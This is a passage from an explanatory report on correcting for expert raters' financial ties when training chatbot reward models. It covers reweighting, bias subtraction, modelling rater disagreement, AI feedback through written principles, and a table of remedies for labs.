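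Mixed panels are expensive. If six people each spend two hours on a rubric at $150 an hour, the rubric costs $1,800. At that price, rubrics for all 1,100 questions in PRBench would cost almost $2 million. A lab would probably reserve panels for disputed questions and for general criteria that it reuses many times.

### Correcting the scores

Another approach is to keep every rater and adjust for the bias afterwards. In the earlier example, where 30% of raters score an answer 0.2 points too high, the lab could give those raters less weight. If an untied rater has a weight of 1, the weight for a tied rater that minimises the total error is:

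weight = v / (v + k × b²)

Here v is the variance of a single rating (0.25 in the example), k is the number of tied raters and b is the size of their bias. A lab that knows the bias can instead subtract it from the tied raters' scores.

| Total error | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 0.169 | 0.078 |
| Drop tied raters | 0.189 | 0.060 |
| Give tied raters the best weight | 0.166 | 0.058 |
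| Subtract half the true bias | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Subtract the exact bias | 0.158 | 0.050 |

The best weight is 0.68 in the small pool and 0.17 in the large one. Reweighting is only slightly better than the simpler choices, but it is never worse, so the lab doesn't need to decide whether a pool is large enough for exclusion. Subtracting the lab's estimate of the bias does at least as well, even if that estimate is only half the true bias.

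A lab that subtracts bias from its ratings must estimate that bias from other questions. If it compares raters with and without ties on a single answer and subtracts the difference, the result is the same as dropping the raters with ties. Subtraction is therefore most useful when a lab has seen how raters with ties behave across many products and wants to correct ratings on a question with few raters.

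In preference training, the lab can make the same correction inside the reward model. The logistic regression used to detect bias has a term, γ × T, for the effect of a tie. The lab can add this term while it fits the rewards to the raters' choices, then leave it out when it trains the chatbot:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap + γ × T)))

In the brand-name example, a γ of about 1.6 would lower the chatbot's brand-name share from 69% to 12%, the same as without conflicted raters. A γ of 0.8 would lower it to 32%.

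All these corrections assume that the raters without ties are right. If the cardiologist prefers drug X because she knows it better, correcting her ratings would remove some of her expertise. Corrections also depend on complete records of ties, and they can't reveal a bias that every rater shares. Raters who know about the correction may exaggerate to compensate for it, as some advisers did in the disclosure experiments. The lab could reduce this problem by not telling raters how large the correction is.

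#### Keeping disagreement

A lab can also model each rater's preferences separately and decide later how to combine them. It might take the median, as in the approximately strategyproof method described earlier, or give equal weight to doctors with different kinds of training. Each rater has to supply enough ratings for a separate model, which is expensive with experts.

Modeling experts separately preserves disagreements that are lost when their scores are averaged. Jafari and colleagues found that averaging the scores of their three psychiatrists raised overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, which is still only fair. For boundaries and disclaimers, where the psychiatrists differed most, the reliability of the averaged scores was only 0.22. A model trained on that average could learn a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. The team recommends training methods that preserve such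 disagreement and learn from it.

If a lab preserves disagreement among its expert raters, a chatbot could tell a patient that doctors disagree about a treatment and explain why. This works well when the disagreement comes from clinical outlook. But if it comes from company payments, reporting both sides would make a commercial preference look like a respectable school of thought. The lab should therefore check whether the disagreement follows the raters' ties to companies before preserving it.

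### Using AI feedback instead

A lab might try to avoid the problem by replacing most raters with a model. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. The model's choices then replace many of the human comparisons used to train the reward model. A model receives no speaking fees, and using one costs much less than hiring a cardiologist. Outsiders can also read a short list of principles far more easily than 100,000 comparisons.

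However, somebody has to write the principles that the grading model applies. A lawyer who writes "advise users to consult a lawyer about legal problems" would affect every legal answer the model compares, so one person's interest could have more influence than in ordinary rating. With a vaguer principle, such as "recommend the treatment with the best evidence", the result depends on how the grading model ranks the evidence.

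The grading model may be biased toward well-known brands or the company that made it. It may also have learned from expert raters during training. If those raters rewarded answers that ended with "consult a lawyer", the model it grades could learn the same habit, even if no lawyers rated that model's answers.

These preferences are easier to test and offset than a person's. A lab can have a model grade the same answer a thousand times with different brand names, with no memory of the earlier versions. The lab can also replace brand names with generic ones before grading. In the survey by Campsall and colleagues, 43 of the 60 organisations already apply this rule to guidelines. Replacing the names would work less well if the model could identify the brand from the description, as models sometimes did in the experiment with product pages. Experts without conflicts of interest would still have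 to check a sample of the grades, and a mixed panel should write any principle that concerns products or professional advice.

### A scheme for a lab

Few labs would apply all these remedies to every question, and most questions don't need them. The table shows which remedies suit each kind of question. The last column gives the best evidence from other fields, because there is none from expert raters with conflicts of interest.

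| Kind of question | Example | Measures | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rater is likely to gain | How bond prices respond to interest rates | Ordinary quality checks and a record of ties | None needed beyond normal practice |
| Competing products, many experts | Warfarin or a newer blood thinner | Recusal, random assignment, and re-checks of one rating in five | A field experiment for assignment and re-checks as part of a package; common practice for recusal |
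| Competing products, few experts | A rare disease with one or two treatments | Tied experts as witnesses, untied graders from nearby fields, and a statistical correction | NICE's practice for witnesses; only calculations for the correction |
| A whole profession gains | Whether to add "consult a lawyer" | A mixed panel for the rubric, and evidence on how people manage without a lawyer | Expert opinion and some guideline practice |

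Within each row, the lab should give protecting rubrics priority over protecting individual grades. If there are too few graders, a cardiologist with a small tie to drug X might still grade answers about blood thinners, provided the lab corrects her scores, but she shouldn't write the grading criteria or set their weights.

A lab could test recusal and re-checks while using them by randomly assigning half of its questions about competing products to the new rules and half to the old ones, then training a small model on each set of ratings. If the new rules work, the model trained under them should be less likely to change its advice when researchers swap the brand names. The lab should also have specialists with no ties to the companies compare the two models' medical accuracy, to check whether the new rules led to a loss of expertise.
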